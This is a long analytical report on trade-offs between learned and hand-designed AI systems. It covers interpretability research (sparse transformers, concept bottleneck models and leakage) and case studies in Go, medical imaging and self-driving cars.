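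Networks of this kind are now the standard approach, but their errors are harder to correct. When a dictionary-based system got the name of a new drug wrong, an engineer could add an entry, whereas an end-to-end system has no dictionary to edit. End-to-end systems can also fail in unfamiliar ways. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2023 that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said.

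### Images: what the 2012 winner kept

ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs, and programs in its annual contest sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per picture and failed if none was right. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million images. It failed on 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

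The runner-up came from a tradition of researchers designing the features a program would look for. SIFT, the best known of these features, describes a small patch of an image by the directions in which brightness changes. A classifier trained on examples then used those descriptions. So a partly learned system lost to one that learned nearly everything, and only the early stages of the losing system were readable.

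AlexNet dropped the designed features but kept convolution, in which the network applies the same small filters at every position in the image. This builds in the assumption that moving a dog to another part of the image doesn't change what it is. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters with 363 weights each, or about 35,000 weights. Learning separate filters for each of the 55 × 55 positions would require about 105 million.

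Later networks dropped most of that design too. In 2020 Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and learns how they relate. It did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million, because convolution had been a substitute for data. Convolutional networks are still used, and updated versions soon matched the Vision Transformer. But leading language models now accept images directly, and hand-designed features have largely disappeared from image recognition.

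### Go: how much human games were worth

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games and then by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. In any position, its network estimates a probability $p$ for each move and a value $v$ for who will win. A tree search then uses those estimates to explore possible continuations, and ends with a better set of move probabilities, $\pi$. After the game, whose result is $z$, training adjusts the network to reduce

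$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a),$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The network thus learns to predict the result and to choose at once the moves $a$ that the search needed time to find. This makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. After a 40-day run, it beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. The second result is more telling because Master used the same learning method but had started from human games and received hand-designed features of the board. Still, Master had been strong enough with that human knowledge to beat every professional it played.

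DeepMind dropped the human games and the designed features, and kept the rules of Go, the symmetry of the board, convolution and tree search. The search mattered enormously. On the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. With a gap of that size, the weaker player would be expected to win about

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(5185-3055)/400}}$$

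of the games, or one in 200,000.

Go programs have been far stronger than people ever since, but some designed structure has returned. KataGo, which David Wu introduced in 2019, surpassed a leading open program using fewer than 30 graphics processors, while the older program had needed thousands. Most of this reduction in hardware came from better general methods, and some came from features specific to Go. Superhuman programs can still be unreliable. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games by exploiting a blind spot that had not shown up in its ordinary results.

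### The bitter lesson, tested

Sutton's lesson from the history of AI is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He observes that researchers often try to build their knowledge into programs, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying, but in the long run leads to a plateau and can even hold back progress. The breakthrough, in his account, eventually comes from the opposite approach of scaling up search and learning. He concludes that people should build in only the methods for discovering things, not what they have already discovered.

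The essay gives no figures, but the encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites two relevant studies. One reviewed 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference and found strong adherence to the lesson's principles. The other found that general techniques for stabilizing training improved a family of reinforcement-learning programs more than techniques designed for reinforcement learning did.

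Sutton's essay names search alongside learning, though its lesson is often summarized as "learned beats designed." One of its main examples, Deep Blue, involved hardly any learning. The chess computer, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined massive search with an evaluation function that its engineers had largely written by hand, so it was an explicitly structured architecture by this report's definition. Its victory is evidence against building chess knowledge into programs to avoid search, but it is little evidence about whether people should design a system's parts.

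The phrase "in the long run" also makes the lesson hard to refute, because anyone can say that learning hasn't had enough time in a field where designed systems still lead. Not every field has as much training data as the ones in Sutton's examples. A game program can generate millions of games and learn the score of each one, and speech and images come with plenty of labeled examples. By contrast, learning became a serious option for predicting antibiotic resistance once there were millions of laboratory results to train on.

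In some tasks, the rule defines the right answer. Chaudhri and colleagues give income tax as an example where curated knowledge does better than learning from data. (They also call chatbots weak at basic arithmetic, which is badly out of date.) A network trained on past tax bills could at best reproduce what the tax code states, and it could also learn any mistakes in the bills.

### Where the human work went

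The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that AI still relies on human ingenuity, which has moved to designing the network, choosing how to train it, and collecting and labeling the data. Convolution is one example of this ingenuity, and the handling of color is another. Brooks mentions an autonomous driving network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red. Engineers could build in a stage that works out an object's true color under different lighting, or they could collect millions more labeled images until the network learns to do this. Brooks regards collecting the images as building in knowledge just as much.

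Brooks also objected to the cost. Chips were improving more slowly, and only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. He thought this was not a sustainable way to make further progress.

Later events contradicted parts of Brooks's argument. He expected training to take many orders of magnitude more computation if a network had to learn what convolution provides. The Vision Transformer's designers reported using about a quarter of the computation of a leading convolutional rival, though they had hundreds of millions of labeled images. As chip improvement slowed, companies bought far more chips, and progress continued. Brooks was right that this would leave a few rich firms in control of the largest systems, which matters for anyone who hopes to hold those firms to account.

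The central point, that human work moves elsewhere, has held up well, but where the work moves matters for governability. An engineer can inspect a color-correction stage, test it by itself and replace it. When the same knowledge is implicit in millions of labels, training spreads it over the network's weights, and there is no color stage to test. People can still inspect the developers' choices, including which data they collected, what they trained the network to optimize, and why. Kroll wants outsiders to demand reasons for these choices, which reveal a good deal about a developer's conduct but much less about why a particular car misread a particular sign.

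Developers also keep designed parts in very capable systems because the systems work better with them. AlphaGo Zero needed its search, and mathematicians now use proof checkers, which are built on formal logic, to verify what learned systems produce. Lenat and Marcus propose a similar combination, in which a language model and a system like Cyc would check each other's conclusions.

### Who would choose the weaker system

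Developers therefore have little incentive to keep structure that only makes a system easier to govern. Buyers can see immediately that one program makes fewer errors than another, but the benefits of tracing and correcting those errors come later and often go to someone else, such as a patient or a benefits claimant. A less capable system that is easier to govern will be used only if someone accepts the lower performance or requires others to accept it.

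A buyer who would have to pay for failures that nobody could explain might accept it. A legislature or regulator could impose it, though the FDA's guidance on clinical software stops short of requiring readable steps.

Requiring a designed system reduces accuracy much more for some tasks than for others. For income tax, the loss is close to zero because the written rule is also the most accurate method. In image recognition in 2012, a regulator who required designed features would have had to justify about 11 more errors in every 100 pictures. The requirement would also have achieved less than it seems, because the classifier that turned those features into an answer was itself learned.

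## Whether opacity comes from learning or from the task

Learned systems displaced designed ones because they capture knowledge that nobody can write down. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this knowledge is unreadable because of the training method or because there is so much of it. If the training method is the cause, a different method might produce systems that are just as capable and much easier to govern. If the amount of knowledge is the cause, an explicitly structured system that could do the same work would be just as hard to read.

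Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known advocate of the view that opacity comes from the learning method. He has complained for years about AI made of giant inscrutable matrices, the tables of numbers inside a trained network. The argument starts from a premise almost everyone accepts, that people can't currently read a large network. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls these systems "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his colleague Chris Olah.

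The next premise is that training makes these systems opaque, since nothing in the process rewards a tidy result. The last premise is that developers could use only methods that always produce systems whose properties they can prove.

Ordinary software gives the last premise some support. It is easy to write a program that is sure to stop, such as one that counts to 100, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether any given program will stop. A programmer who needs a guarantee that a program will stop therefore avoids constructions that make this hard to prove, instead of writing freely and looking for a proof afterwards. Restricting the method can help in this way, but most objections concern whether restricted methods can produce a system that understands speech, which this example doesn't show.

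### Black tires and labeled nodes

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, presents the problem as a dilemma. A capable AI has to know that tires are usually black, and either its programmers wrote this into the source code or they didn't. If they did, they also had to write that muddy tires look brown, and so on for everything else in the world, and the code would become too long and tangled to understand. If they didn't, the source code must define an algorithm that learns about tires. That algorithm could be short and clear, but the algorithm that produced GPT-3 was too, and Yudkowsky considers that language model inscrutable.

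Cyc, the hand-built store of common sense, was an example of the first option and still couldn't do most of what language models do, which supports Byrnes. But Cyc was understandable despite its size, because a reader only had to follow the steps behind a particular answer. Similarly, nobody understands every line of a modern video game engine, but an engineer can find the part that handles friction and change it. Large hand-designed programs like these work well where people already know how to state the rules, as they do for friction.

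A learning algorithm could also store what it learns as a readable program, which would fall between Byrnes's two options. *Position Paper* (2019) proposes this, with the aim of producing programs that are "correct by construction". It acknowledges that source code nobody can understand would be another opaque model.

John Wentworth, another safety researcher, argues that causal diagrams look clear mainly because of their labels. In a standard example, the season affects both rain and the use of a lawn sprinkler, either of which can make the sidewalk wet. Replacing the labels with random strings doesn't change the program's answers. The label "rain" is informative only if the node tracks rain, and checking this is the same job as checking whether a neuron in a network tracks trees. The Boston alert about amiodarone failed in this way when the number in its rule stopped referring to the drug.

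Wentworth's argument is much stronger against learned diagrams than against hand-built ones. An expert who draws a diagram for burglar alarms chooses the labels first and then fills in probabilities that make them true. A billion-node diagram learned from data would have no labels, or only labels that somebody had to verify. People would still know the procedure that computes answers from it, whereas in a neural network they have to discover that as well. How much this helps depends on size. Five unlabeled nodes are easier to understand than 5,000 unlabeled weights, but nobody could understand a trillion unlabeled nodes or weights.

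Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, reaches a similar conclusion by adding properties of neural networks, one at a time, to models people can read, such as small decision trees. Size makes a tree unreadable, because nobody can follow a million nested if-else statements, but a small tree stays readable even with nonlinear relationships or variables that have no everyday meaning. Søgaard admits that this doesn't prove size is the only cause, but reports finding no example in the literature of a small model whose predictions experts couldn't explain.

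The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn attributes the size to the subject matter. People write about nearly everything, real and imagined, so any model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 has to represent all of it, and 1a3orn expects such a model to be hard to interpret however it is built. They also think that matrices are the most readable way we know of to build general intelligence. A network's operations happen in a fixed order and its weights are a file that anyone can copy, while brain cells fire at irregular times and are hard to measure.

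But some opacity does come from learning, because it appears even when the task is trivial. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that had learned to add two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and give the remainder after division by 113. A programmer can do this in one line. The network instead turned the numbers into angles and, for each possible answer $c$, computed values of

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\right)$$

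for several whole numbers $k$. The cosine reaches its maximum when $c$ is the right remainder, so the method works, but the researchers had to do a lot of detective work to find it. Byrnes considers this kind of example unrepresentative because the readable version needs no learned numbers at all, and nobody has a one-line program for English. That is fair, but the example still shows that training can settle on an obscure method when a clear one exists.

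### A theorem about powerful predictors

Wyeth (2025) argues in *Glass box learners want to be black box* that intelligent algorithms tend to become very complicated as they approach the limits of what is possible. The argument uses a mathematical result from Legg (2006), *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, which considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. The complexity $K$ of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. A predictor "can learn" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it.

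Legg proves that if a predictor $p$ can learn every computable sequence with complexity up to $n$, then

$$K(p) > n - c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$ or $p$. In other words, a predictor that can handle everything up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

For any predictor, the proof builds a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, by making each digit the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, a very simple predictor that guesses 0 first and afterwards repeats the last digit it saw will get every digit wrong in the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, even though that sequence is also extremely simple. The program that generates such a sequence only has to run the predictor and reverse its guesses, so it is barely longer than the predictor itself. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity $n$ must therefore have a complexity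 of roughly $n$ or more, because otherwise the sequence built to defeat it would be among those it can learn.

Wyeth applies this to language models. The code that trains one is fairly short, but the trained model that people use is far more complicated and can pick up new patterns from the text of a prompt. Wyeth expects that a short, elegant program for intelligence would also become complicated, learning and modifying itself until it looked like noise.

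The theorem supports this less than it might seem to. It measures the predictor's own program and assumes the predictor can see all the earlier digits, so it sets no minimum on how much the predictor must learn from data. It also covers only predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences designed to make them fail. A program that always predicts 0 can learn sequences of any complexity, as long as every digit after some point is 0. Nobody knows how general a predictor has to be to do well in the real world. Complexity is also different from opacity. Anyone can look up a number in a phone book, even though the book is complex by Legg's measure because no much shorter program could reproduce it.

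The theorem also doesn't show that complex systems are dangerous or that simple ones are safe, since it doesn't cover what a system does with its predictions. Wyeth suspects that a complicated algorithm may be about as safe as a simple one that optimizes the same thing. Short code may not reveal what a system optimizes. Developers know exactly which error a language model's training reduces, but knowing this isn't enough to predict what the finished model will pursue.

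Legg also notes that Gödel's incompleteness theorem constrains the analysis of prediction algorithms beyond a moderate level of complexity, because any sufficiently rich set of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable. This limits what people can prove about how powerful a predictor is, but it doesn't rule out proving something narrower, such as that a program never sends a particular command.

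### What can be read in AlphaGo

People can read only part of how DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo chooses a move. Its search tries a move, then the opponent's likely replies, then its own answers to those, producing a tree of board positions. A Go player can follow any branch and see how the program predicted the game would go. To estimate who is ahead at the end of a branch, the program relies heavily on a neural network, which might give one side a 62% chance of winning. That estimate reflects what the network learned from millions of positions, and there are no further steps behind it that a player could read.

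A developer could add a feature that explains each move by displaying a few continuations that end well. The positions would be real, and the explanation might persuade a novice. But if an expert refuted those continuations, the network's evaluation would stay the same, because it never depended on them.

Chess shows that whether readable rules are enough for a task can depend on how well the program must perform. Readable rules were enough to beat any human, but keeping up with other programs required a neural network that people can't read. Deep Blue beat the world champion with a search and largely hand-written rules for judging positions, both of which people could read. Nobody managed to write comparable rules for Go, and the programs before AlphaGo played only like strong amateurs. This contrast supports 1a3orn's view that the subject matter determines what people can read. But Stockfish,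 a leading chess program, also added a neural network in 2020, when it was already far stronger than any human, because the network judged positions better. Its developers later deleted the hand-written rules.

AlphaGo's goal is also easy to read, because a few lines of code define what counts as winning. Some people on Yudkowsky's side of the debate would therefore accept unreadable knowledge as long as the goals were separate and clear. Early plans at his institute similarly aimed to prove that an AI would keep its original goals while it improved itself, even if nobody could follow its later workings.

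This is a more modest hope than reading everything, but it runs into serious difficulty when the goal depends on a learned concept. The score in Go depends only on the stones on the board, whereas a goal such as protecting people has to use the system's own concept of a person. Somebody would have to find that concept among the learned parts and check that it matches ours, which is Wentworth's labeling problem again. Current language models also don't separate knowledge from goals, since the same weights encode their knowledge and determine how they choose. Even a readable goal does little to help people predict what a system will do. Professional commentators knew that DeepMind had built AlphaGo to win, yet they took one of its best moves against Lee Sedol for a mistake.

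### When a simple model is enough

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin questions whether readability has to cost accuracy in the first place. In 2019 Rudin argued that when the data are a table with meaningful columns, such as a person's age and number of past offenses, simple models often predict as well as complex ones. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the tool for scoring arrested people that ProPublica audited. Rudin and colleagues used an algorithm to find a short list of rules that predicts a new arrest within two years for

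- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and
- anyone with more than three prior offenses.

On records from one Florida county, a list of rules that an algorithm had learned from data was about as accurate as COMPAS, whose formula is a trade secret. So learning doesn't always produce opacity.

Rudin's evidence fits the view that opacity depends on the task. Neither COMPAS nor the rules are right much more than two-thirds of the time, probably because the available facts only weakly predict who will be arrested again, so a more complicated model can add little accuracy. People have also done the hard part in advance by reducing a person's life to a few named variables, whereas a photograph consists of millions of pixels, none of which means anything alone. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that simple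 readable models worked for certain tasks but were insufficient for complex language.

Many decisions about credit, bail and public benefits, however, are based on tabular data. An agency that buys an opaque model for one of these decisions should have to show that the model outperforms a short list of rules.

### Networks trained to be readable

Sparse networks, in which only a few connections or neurons are active, allow a nearly direct test of whether opacity comes from learning or from the task. Researchers can train a normal network and a sparse one on the same text until both predict it equally well, then compare how readable they are. If opacity came entirely from the task, the two networks should be equally readable.

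Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this with small language models trained on children's stories. In the sparse model, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block could be active at a time, which pushed each neuron to specialize. Another language model described the passages that activated a neuron most, then used only that description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a normal model that predicted the stories equally well, where chance would give 50%. So at least part of the normal model's opacity came from the way people had built and trained it. The sparse model did, however, use eight times as many neurons in those blocks.

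In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights, or connections, to be zero. The sparsest models kept about one nonzero weight in a thousand. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team then looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could do the task alone. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in normal models that predicted code equally well.

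In one task, the model had to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In its circuit for this task, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit has nine connections, and removing these few parts badly damages the model's performance on the task.

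Reading a circuit also helped the team predict a failure. A model decided whether a list needed one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a very long list would dilute this average and lead the model to make a mistake. It made that mistake, and so did normal models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues estimate that models with sparse connections need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as normal models of similar ability, both to train and to run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took about a day of a researcher's work, although they had picked tasks that seemed simple. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models remain uninterpreted.

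In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how much sparse training helps. They removed single weights and had a language model describe where each removal changed the predictions. They counted a weight as explained only if the description held up on new text. By this standard, they could explain about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two normal ones. Sparse training therefore made a larger share of the weights explainable, but most of the nonzero weights still lack a reliable short description.

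Other designs may carry a smaller penalty. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports only a small, fixed one for a model that routes much of its output through named concepts. Gao and colleagues found that larger sparse models gave a better trade-off between ability and readability, which is encouraging for Yudkowsky's side. But they allow that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, and no training method could make those easy to read.

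## Learned components joined by readable interfaces

Sparse training is meant to make a network's weights readable. A less demanding compromise is to leave the weights as they are and specify only what passes between the networks. Developers train one network to turn raw input into findings that people already have names for, and another to turn those findings into a decision. Nobody can read either network, but a specialist can read the findings and change any they disagree with.

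### From an X-ray to named findings

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this design on knee X-rays. Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee by looking for signs such as bone spurs and a narrow gap between the bones. In the model, a network $g$ takes the image $x$ and produces a score for each of ten such signs, or concepts. A much smaller network $f$ then turns the ten scores into a predicted grade from 0 to 3:

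$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

The second network never receives the X-ray, so the concepts are a bottleneck that all the information has to pass through.

A radiologist who sees that the model's "bone spur" is only a flaw in the image can change that score, and $f$ recalculates the grade. The radiologist can also change the gap's score to normal to see whether the model would still predict severe arthritis. The method also works outside medicine. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), researchers corrected a misclassified picture by deleting one wrong concept, "a sign that says barbershop".

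The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy much. On the X-rays, the best versions had a typical error of 0.42 of a grade, compared with 0.44 for a standard network trained directly from image to grade. The second task was to identify 200 species of birds in photographs. The best bottleneck model, which used 112 attributes such as wing color, got 19.9% wrong, compared with 17.5% for the standard model. The knee task suits the method unusually well because radiologists use the same signs to decide the grade.

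To simulate a doctor's corrections, the team replaced the model's scores with values that radiologists had recorded. Correcting two concepts cut the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. No doctor used the model in this test, so we don't know how often a busy radiologist would notice a wrong score or change a correct one.

Corrections can also backfire. Koh and colleagues trained some models jointly, adjusting both networks at once to reduce

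$$L_{\text{grade}} + \lambda L_{\text{concepts}},$$

where the two terms measure the errors in the grade and in the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. When $\lambda$ was only 0.01, replacing the model's scores with the true values made the grades slightly worse. The number labeled "bone spur" had stopped being a good measure of bone spurs, and $f$ had adapted to whatever it was instead.

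The version with an $f$ trained separately on the radiologists' values gained most from a full set of corrections. Without corrections it did slightly worse than the others, probably because its $f$ had never learned to allow for $g$'s usual mistakes. So the training method partly determines whether the interface is semantically modular, meaning that each part stays correct when another part changes. An $f$ trained on true concept values can work with any $g$ that gets the concepts right, whereas an $f$ trained on one $g$'s outputs may depend on patterns specific to those outputs.

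### What a concept score can hide

Suppose the model gives a knee a score of 0.71 for "bone spur". The exact value may also encode other information that helps predict the grade, even though the label mentions only bone spurs. Researchers call this leakage. Joint training encourages it because it also adjusts the network that produces the concept scores to reduce errors in the final grade.

*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage by comparing what a predicted concept $\hat{c}$ reveals about the answer with what its true value $c$ reveals:

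$$\text{leakage} = \frac{I(\hat{c}; y) - I(c; y)}{H(y)},$$

or zero if this is negative.

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the final answer $y$, and $I$ is how much of that uncertainty the concept removes. Suppose half of all knees have severe arthritis, which makes $H(y)$ one bit. If 80% of the severe knees and 20% of the others have a bone spur, the true concept removes 0.28 bits. Suppose the model predicts a spur in 90% of the severe knees and 10% of the others. Its prediction removes 0.53 bits, so the leakage is 0.25 bits. Actual bone spurs don't carry that much information about arthritis, so the model must be predicting some spurs from signs of arthritis elsewhere in the knee.

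*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this leakage measure to four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.05. A concept embedding model, which replaces each concept's score with a list of numbers, scored 0.10, and a probabilistic version scored 0.11. An energy-based model scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore does not prove that the concepts affect the decision. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats a direct route around the concepts as itself a source of leakage.

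The lists of numbers in concept embedding models can contain a great deal of information that users don't see. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) used the same collection of bird photographs as Koh and colleagues. Simple classifiers identified the species more accurately from these lists than from the concept scores a user would see, by 5.3 percentage points in one setting and 16.3 in a harder one.

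Leakage undermines the main attraction of these models. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that when a doctor corrects a leaky score, the correction also erases the hidden information, and accuracy can fall. The paper also gives a warning sign, which is a model performing better than anyone could using only the true concepts. Such a model must be getting information from somewhere else.

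One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the second network receives it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way to limit the information the scores carry. Rounding removes anything hidden in the decimal places, but it wouldn't remove the false reports of bone spurs in the example above, which were already yes or no.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) reports two tests of a newer design. The first shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about the image or the answer. A model that still predicts well must be leaking, meaning that it passes information by another route. The second replaces the model's own concept predictions with the true values, which lowers accuracy if the model relies on anything else. The newer design showed no sign of leakage,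 while an older one that reads continuous scores leaked strongly. Two tests can't exclude every hidden route, but a buyer or regulator could demand the same tests.

There is no pressure to leak if the concepts already contain everything in the image that bears on the answer:

$$p(y \mid c, x) = p(y \mid c).$$

A strict bottleneck loses accuracy when its list of concepts is incomplete. Developers can recover that accuracy by adding a side channel from the image to the answer, but Koh and colleagues note that a doctor then can't cleanly correct a single concept, because the side channel may also carry information about it.

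Without leakage, a concept bottleneck makes it easy to inspect the system, attribute failures and correct single cases. If both the grade and a concept are wrong, the doctor knows where to look first. The design helps less with prediction, since people still have to measure how often $g$ misreads an image, and it doesn't determine who is accountable for a mistake.

### Retinal scans at Moorfields

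The most convincing medical example is a system that DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built to determine how urgently a patient needs to see a specialist. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes two networks that work on optical coherence tomography scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina made with near-infrared light.

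The first network produces a tissue map, which assigns each point in the scan to one of 15 classes. The classes cover healthy tissue, signs of disease such as fluid under the retina, and flaws in the image. The network learned from 877 scans, with tissues outlined by hand on about three of the 128 slices in each. The second network takes the map and recommends urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. It learned from the maps of 14,884 scans, each labeled with the best referral decision.

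The system recommended the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 new patients, judged by their later records. The two best of eight clinicians, working from the scans alone, were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% of the patients, and the other six did significantly worse than the system. Five of the eight roughly matched it when they also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes. The system never recommended observation only for a patient who needed urgent referral.

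The team also trained an end-to-end network to go directly from scan to referral, and its error rate was 5.5% too. Using the readable map therefore did not reduce accuracy. This suggests that the map contains nearly everything in the scan that matters for referral. When a bottleneck is that complete, leaking extra information through it would barely improve accuracy.

The most informative test used scans of 116 patients from a different manufacturer's machine, and the system's error rate jumped to 46.6%. The team could see the cause in the maps, where the first network had labeled unfamiliar-looking tissue as extra layers of retina. They outlined tissues in 152 scans from the new machine, retrained the first network on the old and new scans, and left the second network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or four patients, but the sample was too small to show that the system did better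 than on the original machine.

This is a rare demonstration of tracing a fault to one learned component and repairing it there. The repair could have failed, because the second network had learned from maps made by the first, not from hand-drawn ones, and might have come to depend on the first network's quirks. It evidently didn't depend on them much, so the interface was semantically modular in practice. This is probably because "fluid under the retina" means the same thing whichever machine took the scan, and a person can check whether the label is right.

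The repair also saved expensive work, because nobody had to establish the correct referral for any patient scanned on the new machine. How much it saved is uncertain without a comparable attempt to adapt the end-to-end network. A small trial on a third type of scanner was less successful. The error rate fell from 16.4% to 9.8% after the team retrained the first network with six hand-outlined scans.

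Clinicians can inspect the tissue map but not the step from map to referral. The team ran five copies of the first network, and where the maps differ, a clinician can see that the scan is ambiguous. A map with one label for each point might leave out information needed for other diseases. De Fauw and colleagues suggest adding continuous features to it, though this could make the map harder to read and allow leakage again.

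### A test that works without a specialist

IDx-DR, another eye test from 2018, also has a readable middle step but shows users less of it. It checks photographs taken at an ordinary clinic for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. Separate detectors search for signs of the disease such as small hemorrhages, and another algorithm combines their results. If the photographs are good enough to use, the clinic receives only a recommendation to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in a year.

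In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, the first device allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. The trial behind that decision enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. IDx-DR correctly identified 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and 91% of those without it.

IDx-DR's developers can look for faults by testing individual lesion detectors, such as the one for hemorrhages, but a nurse at the clinic can't use the detectors to dispute a result. The clinic can rely on the system's measured error rate. Neither measuring that rate nor holding the company accountable requires readable components. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, argued that makers of autonomous tests should accept liability for their errors, and the company took out malpractice insurance.

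The company is now called Digital Diagnostics and has renamed the test LumineticsCore. The Moorfields system, whose map was much more useful to a specialist, doesn't seem to have reached routine care. Pearse Keane, one of its lead researchers, later worked on RETFound, a 2023 model that learned from 1.6 million unlabeled retinal images and has no intermediate tissue map. This history is weak evidence about which design is better, because IDx-DR was a commercial product that went through a trial and an approval process, while the Moorfields system was a research project.

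### From camera to steering wheel

Early self-driving cars had readable interfaces throughout. Perception software listed the objects around the car, prediction software estimated where each would go next, and planning software chose a path. After a near miss, an engineer could check whether the car had failed to detect a cyclist or had detected the cyclist but misjudged their speed.

Tesla deliberately replaced its modular approach with a single network that takes in video and other sensor data and produces the car's next action. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), who heads the company's AI team, concedes that the modular approach was much easier to debug. One reason for the change is that people can't write down all their preferences about driving. Elluswamy shows a car crossing into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, and says it would be very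 hard to write a formula that weighs the puddle against the risk of using the other lane.

Elluswamy's other main argument is that the interface between perception and planning can leave out critical information, including how uncertain the perception software was. For instance, a module might label an object a plastic bag after estimating only a 60% chance that it wasn't a rock, and the planner would then drive over it.

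Tesla's network can still produce output that engineers can read, such as a 3D map of the scene, labels for traffic lights, and explanations of its decisions in words. Elluswamy calls these outputs auxiliary because only the control actions drive the car. Koh and colleagues explain that if a model predicts concepts alongside its answer, instead of using them to reach it, changing a concept doesn't change the answer. So an engineer can read that the network identified a red light and still not be sure that this is why the car braked.

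Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, combines a few large models with a separate AI-based safety layer, which checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects the old collection of small modules as "spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. It also rejects a pure end-to-end system because it is hard to understand how such a system makes decisions.

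Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three models. The first combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The second, built with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. The third uses their outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path. The models exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. During training, error signals flow back through all the models. The system also produces readable descriptions of objects and the road, which Waymo uses to check paths while the car is driving, run realistic simulations, and evaluate how well the car drove.

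So Waymo's readable objects aren't a bottleneck either, because the embeddings can carry information that the object list leaves out. But the objects help the safety layer reject a path, so they have more influence over the car than a purely auxiliary output has. Engineers can also test the part that reports objects separately, by comparing its reports with the objects that were really there.

The companies' designs are more alike than their marketing suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who points out that developers can keep separate modules and still train them end-to-end. The British company Wayve promotes a single end-to-end network, but its diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system".

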